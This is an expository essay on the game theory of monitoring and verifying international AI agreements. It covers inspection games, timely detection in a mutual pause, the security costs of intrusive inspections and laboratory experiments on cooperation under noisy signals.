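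A more severe punishment lets inspectors require stronger evidence and still deter cheating. If the race lasts only four periods, they have to lower the bar to a score of about 2.4. Even though the races are shorter, false alarms then do the parties about four times as much harm as under the strictest workable rule with a permanent race. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a general form of this pattern. It proves that players can limit themselves to extreme responses, in which each signal leads to one of the best or worst continuations available. This is called the "bang-bang" property, and under certain conditions an efficient equilibrium must have it.

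Their method was to look for sets of payoffs that support themselves, meaning that the players can reach every payoff in the set by choosing suitable actions today and promising each other continuations from the same set tomorrow. The method also implies that the set of average payoffs the players can reach in equilibrium does not shrink as they become more patient. The sharp fall to 1.17 in the earlier table therefore comes from the fixed alarm rule and the permanent race, and patient parties could do better with a different arrangement.

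The prospect of renegotiation also weakens the threat of a permanent race. After an alarm, both states would gain by negotiating a new agreement, and if each expects this, neither has much reason to fear the alarm. Game theorists usually set this problem aside by assuming that players follow the equilibrium they are in. But governments do renegotiate, so the lower thresholds that come with permanent punishment are optimistic.

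### Knowing who cheated

In Green and Porter's cartel model, the firms can punish one member only through a price war, which lowers profits for the whole industry. Parties that can tell who probably cheated can punish with less total loss by moving benefits from the suspect to the other side.

Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, studied players who see a public outcome that reveals the actions imperfectly. They showed that, under certain conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that the earlier folk theorem allowed under perfect monitoring, even if the signals are very noisy. The main condition is that the players can act in such a way that a violation by one never produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as a violation by another.

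This is encouraging for technology sharing, where the leader and the laggard cheat in different ways. Unusual chip purchases by the laggard suggest secret research, while a series of transfers containing little knowledge suggests that the leader is hiding discoveries. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gains as much from withholding a unit of knowledge as the laggard loses. A short delay in transfers would therefore punish a suspected laggard without reducing the total benefit, and an extra transfer could compensate the laggard if the leader was the suspect.

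Other signs don't identify a cheater. For example, a smaller gap than expected between the two states could mean that the laggard did forbidden research or that the leader had bad luck. The theorem also doesn't specify how patient the players have to be. If the signals are very noisy, the players might have to be more patient than any government facing an election or a party congress.

Better signals widen the range of possible agreements. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that players who don't randomise can reach a larger set of payoffs when the signal improves in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is better than another in this sense if adding random noise to it could reproduce the other. The parties lose nothing from a better signal because they could always ignore the extra information.

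Many real improvements don't meet this standard. Suppose one monitoring system detects 30 per cent of violations in a period and raises false alarms 2 per cent of the time, while another detects 60 per cent with 15 per cent false alarms. Neither is better in Blackwell's sense. With d = 0.9 and a permanent race after an alarm, both deter cheating, but the average payoff is 1.85 under the first system and 1.43 under the second. A government that chose by detection rate alone would therefore pick the one with the lower payoff.

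### When someone has to decide to look

In the repeated game, monitoring is automatic and free. Real inspections take staff and money, so a government has to decide each time whether one is worthwhile. Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied this decision in the 1960s to analyse arms control treaties (Ferguson and Melolidakis, *On the Inspection Game*). Researchers have since used models of this kind, called inspection games, to study auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys these applications.

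A small example shows why some cheating remains. Suppose an inspection lowers the inspecting party's payoff by 1 and always reveals a violation. A violation lowers that party's payoff by 10 if it goes unnoticed and by 5 if the inspection finds it. The table lists the inspecting party's payoff first and the other party's second.

| | Other party complies | Other party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1, 2 | −6, 1 |
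| Do not inspect | 0, 2 | −10, 3 |

If the inspecting party were certain that the other party would comply, it would not pay for an inspection. If the other party were certain that there would be no inspection, it would cheat. But if the inspecting party were certain of cheating, it would inspect, and the other party would then prefer to comply. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomise.

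The inspecting party has to inspect half the time, because cheating then brings the other party an average of 2, the same as complying. This rate equals the threshold (T − C)/(T − R) from the single decision, but here the inspecting party chooses it. The other party has to cheat 20 per cent of the time. If it cheated less, inspecting would not be worthwhile, and if it cheated more, the inspecting party would always inspect.

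If a heavier penalty lowers R from 1 to −1, the inspecting party needs to inspect only a quarter of the time. The other party still cheats 20 per cent of the time, because the rate of cheating depends on the inspector's costs and losses. Cutting the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 lowers that rate to 10 per cent.

### Announcing a policy

The inspecting party can do much better by committing in advance to how often it will inspect. Suppose that in the example it announces a probability just above one half, and the other party believes it. Cheating then has a slightly lower expected payoff than complying, so the other party complies. The inspecting party's average loss falls from 2 to about 0.5, which is just the cost of the inspections.

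*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) bases its solution on an asymmetry between the two sides. The inspector can openly announce how often it will inspect, but the other party can't gain by announcing that it will cheat, because it has already promised to comply. Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. The term doesn't refer to technological leadership, so in an AI agreement the laggard might well be the leader in this sense when it checks transfers from the party that is ahead.

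A commitment to inspect is hard to keep. Once the other party has decided to comply, every inspection looks like a waste of money, which gives a finance ministry a reason to cut funding. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) describes a verifiable randomising device, such as a roulette wheel, that would decide in each period whether an inspection takes place. A treaty could specify the device and the probability of inspection, so that neither side had to trust the other's willingness to keep paying for inspections.

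False alarms complicate matters, but announcing inspection procedures in advance can still deter cheating. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied inspections over time in which the inspector makes such an announcement but may accuse an innocent party. They found that under reasonable assumptions the other side still complies. The inspector then has to choose its statistical tests well, which is why Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing. An ordinary statistical test is used to check whether data fit an assumption, whereas an inspector's data may come from someone who knows the test and is trying to pass it.

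### A limited number of inspections

A treaty may limit the number of inspections, and the inspected party can count them. Dresher analysed this situation in 1962. The smallest version has two years, one inspection and one planned violation. The inspected party gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse.

With only one inspection for the two years, the inspector can cover only one of them. In equilibrium, it inspects in the first year with a probability of one third, and the other party cheats that year with the same probability. If the other party waits and sees the inspector use its inspection in the first year, it cheats in the second without risk. Over the two years, the probability of a violation is about 56 per cent, and the probability that the inspector catches one is only 11 per cent.

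*Recursive Inspection Games* extends the analysis to any number of periods, inspections and violations. It also covers the case Maschler introduced, in which a detected violation harms both sides because it means the agreement has failed. If the inspector can commit to a policy in that case, the other party complies while any inspections remain and starts cheating when they run out. In the two-year version, the inspector still inspects in the first year with a probability of one third, and the other party now cheats only after such an inspection.

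A fixed quota of inspections is therefore a poor design, because a cheater knows it is safe to begin once the quota is used up. *Recursive Inspection Games* proposes, as one extension, a treaty that sets an overall frequency of inspections and leaves the timing to a public random device. The other party would then never know that no inspections remained.

von Stengel's model also deals with violations that build on each other. One of his examples is a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the theft that completes a bomb is the most valuable. The inspector's best policy turns out not to depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which is fortunate, since an inspector rarely knows. This holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained. In an AI agreement, the penalty is mostly the loss of future transfers, which does not grow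 as a covert project nears its goal. An inspector there would want to look harder towards the end, without knowing when the end is near.

### Better detection with unexpected effects

An inspector who gets better equipment may use it less. *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) derives several such "paradoxes of information" from a model of arms control with no outside enforcer.

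In the inspection example, suppose an inspection finds a violation only 80 per cent of the time. To keep the overall detection probability at one half, the inspecting party has to inspect in 62.5 per cent of periods, and the other party cheats in 25 per cent. With equipment that never misses, inspections fall to 50 per cent and cheating to 20 per cent. A given violation is still detected half the time, because that is the probability that makes the other party indifferent between cheating and complying. The better equipment reduces both inspections and cheating, but it would seem to have failed if judged by how often it caught someone.

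Good equipment can also produce evidence that is harder to interpret. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* argues that a system that gives more ambiguous evidence may deter violations better and raise fewer false alarms than the unambiguous kind American officials wanted for checking Soviet compliance. A reliable system makes a suspicious reading more convincing, but it also discourages cheating, so the other side is less likely to have cheated.

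Suppose that under a poor system the other party cheats 40 per cent of the time, inspectors detect 60 per cent of violations, and 10 per cent of innocent periods produce an alarm. An alarm then has an 80 per cent chance of indicating real cheating. If a better system detects 90 per cent of violations, has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and reduces cheating to 5 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 49 per cent. Officials can be less sure that any given alarm is real, although there is far less cheating overall. If they had to be nearly certain of guilt before responding, the better system would be useless as a deterrent.

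### When larger violations are easier to find

All these examples treat a violation as something of fixed size, but a cheater can usually choose how much to cheat. Suppose a violation of size x brings a gain of x if it stays hidden and a loss of 10 if the other side finds it. Let the detection probability be

1 − exp(−(x/10)²),

which is close to zero for small violations and approaches 100 per cent for very large ones. The average gain from cheating is then (x + 10) exp(−(x/10)²) − 10. The threshold from the single decision becomes x/(x + 10), because T − C is x and T − R is x + 10.

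| Size of violation | Detection probability | Detection needed to deter it | Average gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 0.9 |
| 3.7 | 13% | 27% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 22% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 7.5 | 43% | 43% | 0 |
| 10 | 63% | 50% | −2.6 |

The average gain is greatest for a violation of about 3.7 units (where x² + 10x = 50), which the inspector detects 13 per cent of the time. Above about 7.5 units, the cheater gains nothing on average. A rational cheater would therefore choose a moderate violation that will probably stay hidden, and the inspector's success in detecting large projects would not deter that choice.

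Doubling the loss from 10 to 20 reduces the best violation from 3.7 units to 2.2. Keeping the loss at 10 but making the inspector twice as sensitive, so that it detects a violation of 5 units as often as it used to detect one of 10, reduces the best violation to 1.1. Neither change reduces it to zero, because the detection curve is almost flat for very small violations. If the curve rose steeply from the start, as with 1 − exp(−x/5), no violation of any size would benefit the violator. Deterring all cheating therefore depends on how well the inspector can detect the smallest violations, which makes full compliance verification so demanding.

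A cheater can also exploit the flat part of the curve by splitting a large project into smaller ones. A single violation of 14.6 units has a 12 per cent chance of staying hidden. Four violations, each a quarter of that size, have a 59 per cent chance of all staying hidden if the inspector judges each one separately. An inspector looking for large-scale cheating therefore has to combine evidence from different places and years, so that four small chip purchases by apparently unrelated companies count as a single large purchase.

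The example also assumes that gains grow steadily with size. In a race for transformative AI, a covert project might bring almost nothing until it was large enough to succeed, and then an enormous prize. Suppose success takes 8 units. The inspector would find a project of that size 47 per cent of the time, which deters a cheater only if the prize is worth less than about 9. Deterring a cheater from a prize of 100 would require a 91 per cent chance of detection, which on this curve the inspector reaches only for projects of about 15.5 units or more.

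With steady gains, an agreement can tolerate the violation of 3.7 units as long as it cannot endanger the leader. If a covert project needs 8 units to change the strategic position, the leader can expect some cheating and still be safe, provided the laggard can't assemble the 8 units from smaller pieces. If 3 units are enough, the agreement fails to protect the leader, even though the inspector would find a 20-unit project 98 per cent of the time.

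## Why detection must come in time, and what limits it

A threat to resume the race no longer works once the cheater has reached transformative AI, because it already has what it was cheating to get. Deterrence therefore depends on the probability of detecting a violation early enough to respond.

Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding a covert project that needs 12 months to succeed. If the other state can respond at once, the chance of finding the project in time is 72 per cent. If that state needs four months to agree on and carry out a response, the inspectors must find the project in the first eight months, and the chance falls to 57 per cent. If the project needs only five months and the response still takes four, they must find it in the first month, and the chance is 10 per cent.

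### What a violator fears after detection

Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will deter a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Fred Iklé was then writing for RAND and later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He returned to the problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection – What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

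Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget violations quickly. He thought sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also thought the injured country might hesitate to respond if doing so endangered policies it cared about more. A violator that foresees this hesitation may cheat even if it expects to be caught.

Iklé also divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures recreate the situation that would have existed without the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than that. Iklé doubted that restorative measures would deter much, because a cheater could reason, "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the earlier example of a single decision, a successful violation was worth 10 and compliance 6. If a detected cheater also ended up with 6, even a 99 per cent chance of detection would not deter cheating.

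A restorative response deters cheating better when the violator values the agreement much more than a race. Technology sharing can help, because a laggard that returns to the race also loses its transfers. Punitive measures would deter better still, but Iklé pointed out that they require the injured country to spend more on defence and risk fiercer competition. It also has to convince the violator beforehand that it will do both.

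Disputes over evidence can also use up the time available to respond. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. He adds that other governments may find it more convenient to argue with the United States about evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

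### A pause that becomes harder to protect

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring an AI agreement needs when the response window shrinks over time. The agreement is a mutual pause in which the leader and the laggard stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. It does not include technology transfers.

At each review date, each of the two countries decides whether to keep pausing or advance in secret. Their payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

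| | Laggard pauses | Laggard advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

To calculate these payoffs, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks out successfully. The assumed chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country in a mutual pause therefore expects 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that breaks out successfully expects 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

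If a country finds out in time that its rival is advancing, it can restart its own programme. Restarting gives it a payoff of 1.0, compared with 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. Restarting also reduces the violator's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month. If the response window is *w* months long, the chance of finding a breakout in time is 1 − exp(−*mw*). A country complies if the expected gain from a breakout is no greater than the gain from the pause, with both measured against a race:

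exp(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0.

The minimum *mw* is therefore ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, which corresponds to a 32 per cent chance of timely detection. The threshold formula for a single decision gives the same chance, 0.7/2.2.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, so deterrence requires a detection rate of about 0.032 per month, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation. The pause can still hold, even though this is longer than the window, because a violator would lose more from a race than it would gain from a breakout.

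The rate of monitoring is also limited, because neither country will accept more monitoring than its gain from the agreement justifies. Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of *m* reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months to deter cheating.

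### Why the window shrinks

Gan takes the starting positions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The laggard starts about six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because much of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. In Gan's calibration, these ideas account for 81 per cent of the laggard's progress at first. The laggard gains less from them as the gap closes, so it has to close the rest mostly through its own slower research.

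During the pause, both countries keep adding computing capacity, which doubles every six months. The same number of researchers can then test their ideas on more machines, which speeds up research, though less than proportionally. A laggard that breaks out after two years can therefore catch the paused leader in 5.74 months, even though neither country improved its AI systems during the pause.

The table combines Gan's results with a calculation of the best chance of timely detection that both countries would pay for.

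| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed | Best detection chance both would pay for | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 49% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 43% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 38% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 33% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 27% | 0.70 |

Deterring a breakout requires at least a 32 per cent chance of detection throughout the pause. After month 18.9, the monitoring needed to achieve that would cost more than the pause is worth. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

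A fixed deadline for detection would hide this problem. If the parties promised to detect any breakout within a year, inspectors who took ten months would always meet the deadline. But a laggard that began its breakout in month 12 of the pause would catch up in 8.61 months, before they detected it. The deadline has to shorten as the pause goes on, or the pause has to end sooner.

### What changes the date

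Gan also varies the assumptions behind the main example, with these results.

| Situation | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
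| Laggard has as much computing capacity as the leader | never possible |
| Equal rivals, and a 6-month lead is decisive | never possible |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last almost until its planned end at 36 months. After month 31.8, a laggard no longer has time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. One extra month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months, so a government that wants a long pause should prepare its response in advance as well as pay for inspectors.

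A pause is hardest to start and sustain between near-equal rivals. At the start of the pause, a laggard that is six months behind but has as much computing capacity as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country will buy that much at the original price. At half the price, the two could begin a pause, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

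If the two countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Monitoring cannot deter cheating if any lead is decisive. Whether the two can make an agreement therefore depends on how large a lead must be before the one behind can no longer respond.

The last workable month also depends on how much strategic control each side could expect from a race. If the leader could expect 55 per cent instead of 50, the laggard would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to break out. The last workable month would then fall from 18.9 to 10.8.

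If a race would be very dangerous, the leader's threat to restart may not be credible. In Gan's simulations of rapid AI progress, a race that begins at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the main example. A leader that discovered a breakout at that point would prefer to keep waiting, because restarting would make a catastrophe much more likely. Safety research slowly lowers the risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The pause can hold only from then until month 10.4.

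If a race is less dangerous, with a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart it is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth less. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement then lasts only a few days.

### If a country insists on 95 per cent

A 32 per cent chance of detection deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it offers little protection against one that miscalculates or is willing to gamble, because an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A cautious government might therefore demand more monitoring than deterrence requires.

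At the start of the pause in this example, the most monitoring that both countries would buy gives about a 49 per cent chance of finding a breakout in time, and a country can't demand much more than that. A 95 per cent chance would require 0.25 findings per month and cost each country 6.7, more than four times what it gains from pausing, so a country that insisted on it would get no agreement.

Halving the cost of monitoring raises the best affordable chance to 74 per cent, which is still too low. For 95 per cent to be affordable, monitoring would have to cost less than about 22 per cent of Gan's figure at the start and less than about 11 per cent by month 24.

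The amount of risk a country will tolerate can therefore matter as much as how good its inspectors are. Gan's agreement is an option only for governments that accept at least a 50% chance of missing a breakout if one occurs, and that rely on deterrence to make an attempt unlikely.

### From a pause to technology sharing

The most important difference between a pause and a technology-sharing agreement is that the leader keeps working when it shares. In Gan's model, a laggard can never overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the laggard could through its own research. As the model is calibrated, a laggard at the same level of capability would do research at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. A leader working at full speed would therefore not face the same shrinking window.

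Timely detection is still needed because a laggard doing secret research may win by luck. A leader might also slow down to make its systems safer, and the problem in Gan's model would then return, especially if the laggard kept adding computing capacity.

Transfers strengthen deterrence mainly when the leader can stop them quickly. Suppose a sharing clause moves 0.2 of the value of the pause from the leader to the laggard, so that complying brings the leader 2.3 and the laggard 2.7. If the laggard loses this benefit as soon as it starts to cheat, then under Gan's formula the agreement lasts until about month 26 instead of month 18.9. If it keeps the benefit throughout a successful breakout, which is more likely when the breakout is secret, the agreement lasts only until about month 18.

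These dates are illustrations because, as Gan acknowledges, no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, even though in Gan's simulation a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. The result therefore matters most if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

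In Gan's model, findings are always true and public, so it leaves out false alarms, which would raise the amount of monitoring needed. The model also covers one review at a time and so omits the value of future renewals, which could make cooperation easier.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

A government that fears detecting cheating too late may act on weak evidence. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines this danger in a model of military investment. When a state can see its rival's investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the rival from attempting a large and rapid shift in power, and peace prevails. When investments can be hidden, the rival may try to complete such a shift before the state can stop it. The state anticipates this and may attack even without conclusive evidence.

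Suppose the leader has to choose now between restarting and waiting, and will learn nothing more before the window closes. Under Gan's payoffs, restarting brings 1.0 whether or not the laggard is cheating, because it always begins a race. Waiting brings 0.6 if the laggard is cheating and 2.5 if it isn't. The leader should therefore restart only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the laggard is cheating.

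If being overtaken would bring a payoff of −5 instead of 0.6, the leader should restart the race when it is only 20 per cent sure that the laggard is cheating. Most of the races it restarted at that level of suspicion would be against innocent laggards. High stakes and poor evidence can therefore end an AI agreement even if neither side cheats. Better monitoring can help a government catch violations and also reassure it that its rival is complying.

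### What inspections give away

More monitoring would solve many of these problems, but it can also make the inspected state less secure. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections usually cost very little compared with weapons, and that the main obstacle is the risk that inspectors confirming compliance will also learn how to defeat the state. A visit to a military base, for example, can show that it holds no forbidden weapons but also how to attack it.

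The model has one state that may arm and another that monitors it. In each period, the monitoring state attacks, takes some other costly action such as building more weapons, or offers to settle their disputes. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. Without inspectors, the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence. Inspectors make it more likely to detect arming, but they may also help it do better in a conflict.

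An agreement without inspectors can hold if

*d*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*]*S* ≥ *dsG* − *k*.

Here *d* is the discount factor, *s* is the chance that one period of arming succeeds, and *q* is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding arming and conflict, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what successful arming would be worth compared with punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying.

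Suppose the disputed issues are worth 20 in total. A conflict would leave the monitoring state with 12 and the other state with 6, and would destroy the remaining 2. If the other state armed successfully, it could expect 16 instead of 6. One period of arming costs 0.5 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and *d* is 0.95. The agreement then needs a detection probability of at least 15 per cent.

If intelligence services have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting cheating, the monitoring state needs inspectors. Suppose inspectors raise that chance to 50 per cent, but what they learn also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. The monitoring state will then keep the agreement only if it gets at least as much as it could now win by attacking, which leaves less to reward the other state. If the inspections raise the value of attacking from 12 to more than about 13.1, the agreement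 fails.

Perfect inspections would raise this limit only to about 13.5. Above that, no amount of inspection can sustain the agreement, because any inspection that reveals that much makes an attack too attractive. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three historical cases, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In one of them, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War of 1991. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had nothing to hide at that stage, but believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other states that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes for good, which contributed to the war of 2003.

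Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because they might expose weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreement of the period limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without the owner's help. During the Cold War, too, the superpowers mostly limited weapons each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought inspectors would learn little beyond whether the other side was complying.

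Earlier scholars gave more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because the parties have refused the inspections that would satisfy the hawks. But politics may still affect when governments are willing to accept the danger. In a more recent book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings then choose light monitoring, while rivals that expect deception choose intensive verification.

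In AI, an inspector might learn where a country keeps its chips, how it protects them and which methods its laboratories use. Knowing where the chips are and how they are protected would help an enemy sabotage a data centre. Revealing the methods is a particular problem for technology sharing, because a laggard that searched the leader's laboratories for hidden discoveries would learn them, and the leader would have little left to trade.

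Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out this kind of harm. If Coe and Vaynman are right that inspection budgets are usually small, Gan's financial limit may be too low, but fear of exposure could impose a separate limit. Paying for the inspectors would not remove that second limit, because the information they collected would still strengthen one side against the other.

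Outside observation avoids much of this difficulty, as it did when the interwar powers counted warships. One reason to settle for detecting only large-scale cheating is therefore that the parties can reveal less.

### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

Information from inspections can also change how carefully a country works if the agreement later collapses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager modelled two states that race to use a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with a certain research capability and chooses how much to spend on safety. Safety spending reduces the chance of a disaster but slows the state down.

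A state that learns it is far behind may give up the race, which lowers the risk. But if two states discover that they are close, each may neglect safety to get ahead.

The result depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the formula that Trager and his co-authors use, a state's chance of winning rises with its lead in performance. If two states are level and one gains a lead of 0.1 by spending less on safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent when the decisiveness of the race is 1, and to 73 per cent when it is 10. The larger gain gives the state a much stronger reason to spend less on safety.

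Trager and his co-authors find that, unless small leads are highly decisive, the race is safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The United States, for example, hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

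The exception may apply to transformative AI, if the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. An inspection report showing that the trailing country was only weeks behind could then make a later race more reckless. But the model includes no agreement or punishment, so it doesn't show that such a report would do more harm than good while the parties were still complying, when it might prevent a violation that would have started the race.

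### Checks that reveal less and report sooner

Privacy-preserving checks can avoid part of this trade-off. An ideal check would confirm that a computation obeyed the rules without revealing the code, the data or the result. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would raise the probability of detection without improving the inspector's prospects in a conflict. The OpenMined demonstration that Harack describes suggests that some of this is already possible, at least among parties willing to cooperate.

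Such a check can also keep a rival's level of capability private. That would be useful in a close and decisive race, but it would also prevent a party from being reassured by learning that its rival is far behind. The parties might therefore want to disclose some general information about capability separately.

The protection is incomplete because someone still has to install the equipment or confirm that it works, and that person may learn where the chips are and how their owner guards them. Each party also has to trust that the other hasn't hidden a way to read its secrets or falsify the results. Harack's doubts about whether current technology could resist a great power apply to both dangers.

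Speed is the main argument for building checks into or around AI chips. Suppose inspectors visit a data centre on the same date every year and always find a violation if there is one. A laggard that begins a breakout the day after a visit will have almost 12 months before the next, so the inspectors would miss a response window of 5.74 months. Monthly checks would leave at least 4.7 months for a response, and a device that reported a violation within a day would leave nearly all of the window.

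Fast reports would also let the leader stop its transfers sooner, and sharing deters cheating most when transfers can be stopped quickly. But frequent checks create more chances for false alarms. If 10,000 devices each report once a day and one report in a million is a false alarm, the parties will receive three or four false alarms a year. They would need a quick way to investigate them, such as an inspection at short notice, and each investigation would use up some of the time they have to respond.

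A device can report only on the chip it is attached to. If a laggard secretly bought chips and ran them in a hidden data centre, the system would get no readings from them, however fast it was. Even an agreement with reliable hardware checks would therefore need a way to find undeclared chips before the laggard could catch up.

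## Laboratory experiments on cooperation with imperfect monitoring

Models of trigger strategies assume that each party correctly works out what it would gain by cheating. To see what people do, economists have paid students to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does.

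A laboratory game can't go on forever, so after each round a computer ends it with a fixed probability. If the chance of continuing is 90 per cent, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and players have the same reason to care about the future as they would in an endless game with a discount factor of 0.9. When a game ends, each student starts another with a new partner.

### As the signal gets worse

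Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy*, varied how much players could learn about each other's choices. They recruited 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University and set a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one. Each player earned 25 points in a round if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 28 and the other 15.

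After each round, both players saw the same number, which was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected, plus a random error. A player might treat a number below 19 as a sign of defection, and the table shows how often the number would fall below 19. It also compares the students' payoffs with the highest payoffs possible in a symmetric equilibrium, on a scale where 0 is constant defection and 1 is constant cooperation.

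| Noise level | Alarms when both cooperate | Alarms when one defects | Highest payoff in theory | Students' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Low (1) | 18% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Medium (4) | 39% | 61% | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| High (10) | 45% | 55% | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal at all | – | – | 0 | 0.27 |

In theory, cooperation in this game should collapse suddenly as noise increases. A strict trigger strategy can deter defection only if a defection makes an alarm at least a third more likely. At the high noise level, a defection makes an alarm at most 22 per cent more likely, whatever threshold the players choose, so no such strategy works. By Aoyagi and Fréchette's formula, the best possible payoff falls to about 0.24 as noise approaches 5.5, then drops straight to zero.

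The students' payoffs declined more gradually than in theory. Among the noise levels with a signal, the largest fall from one level to the next came between 4 and 10, where the theory predicts a collapse, but at 10 the students still kept almost half the benefit of cooperation. Their payoffs moved closer to the theory with practice, rising from game to game at the three lower noise levels and falling when the signal was very noisy or missing.

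Students who received no signal still reached a cooperation level of 0.27, so some of the cooperation did not depend on monitoring. Aoyagi and Fréchette attribute the generally high level of cooperation to their choice of payoffs. In one-round games that Pedro Dal Bó ran with less favourable payoffs, cooperation was just over 5 per cent. It would therefore be unwise to rely on goodwill if monitoring failed in an AI agreement.

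### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Few of the students stopped cooperating permanently after a single low number, as a strict trigger strategy requires. In most of Aoyagi and Fréchette's treatments, the best-fitting strategy was to cooperate if the latest number was above some threshold and defect if it was below. Players using this strategy punished a low number immediately, but would cooperate again after one round if the next number was high enough.

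Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, found that players were more patient with a first offence. They studied 384 people at a Harvard laboratory, in games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. The computer sometimes reversed a player's choice without telling the partner, who saw only the result and couldn't tell whether a defection was intended. A government would face a similar doubt if it discovered forbidden research at a rival's laboratory but didn't know whether the rival's leaders had approved it.

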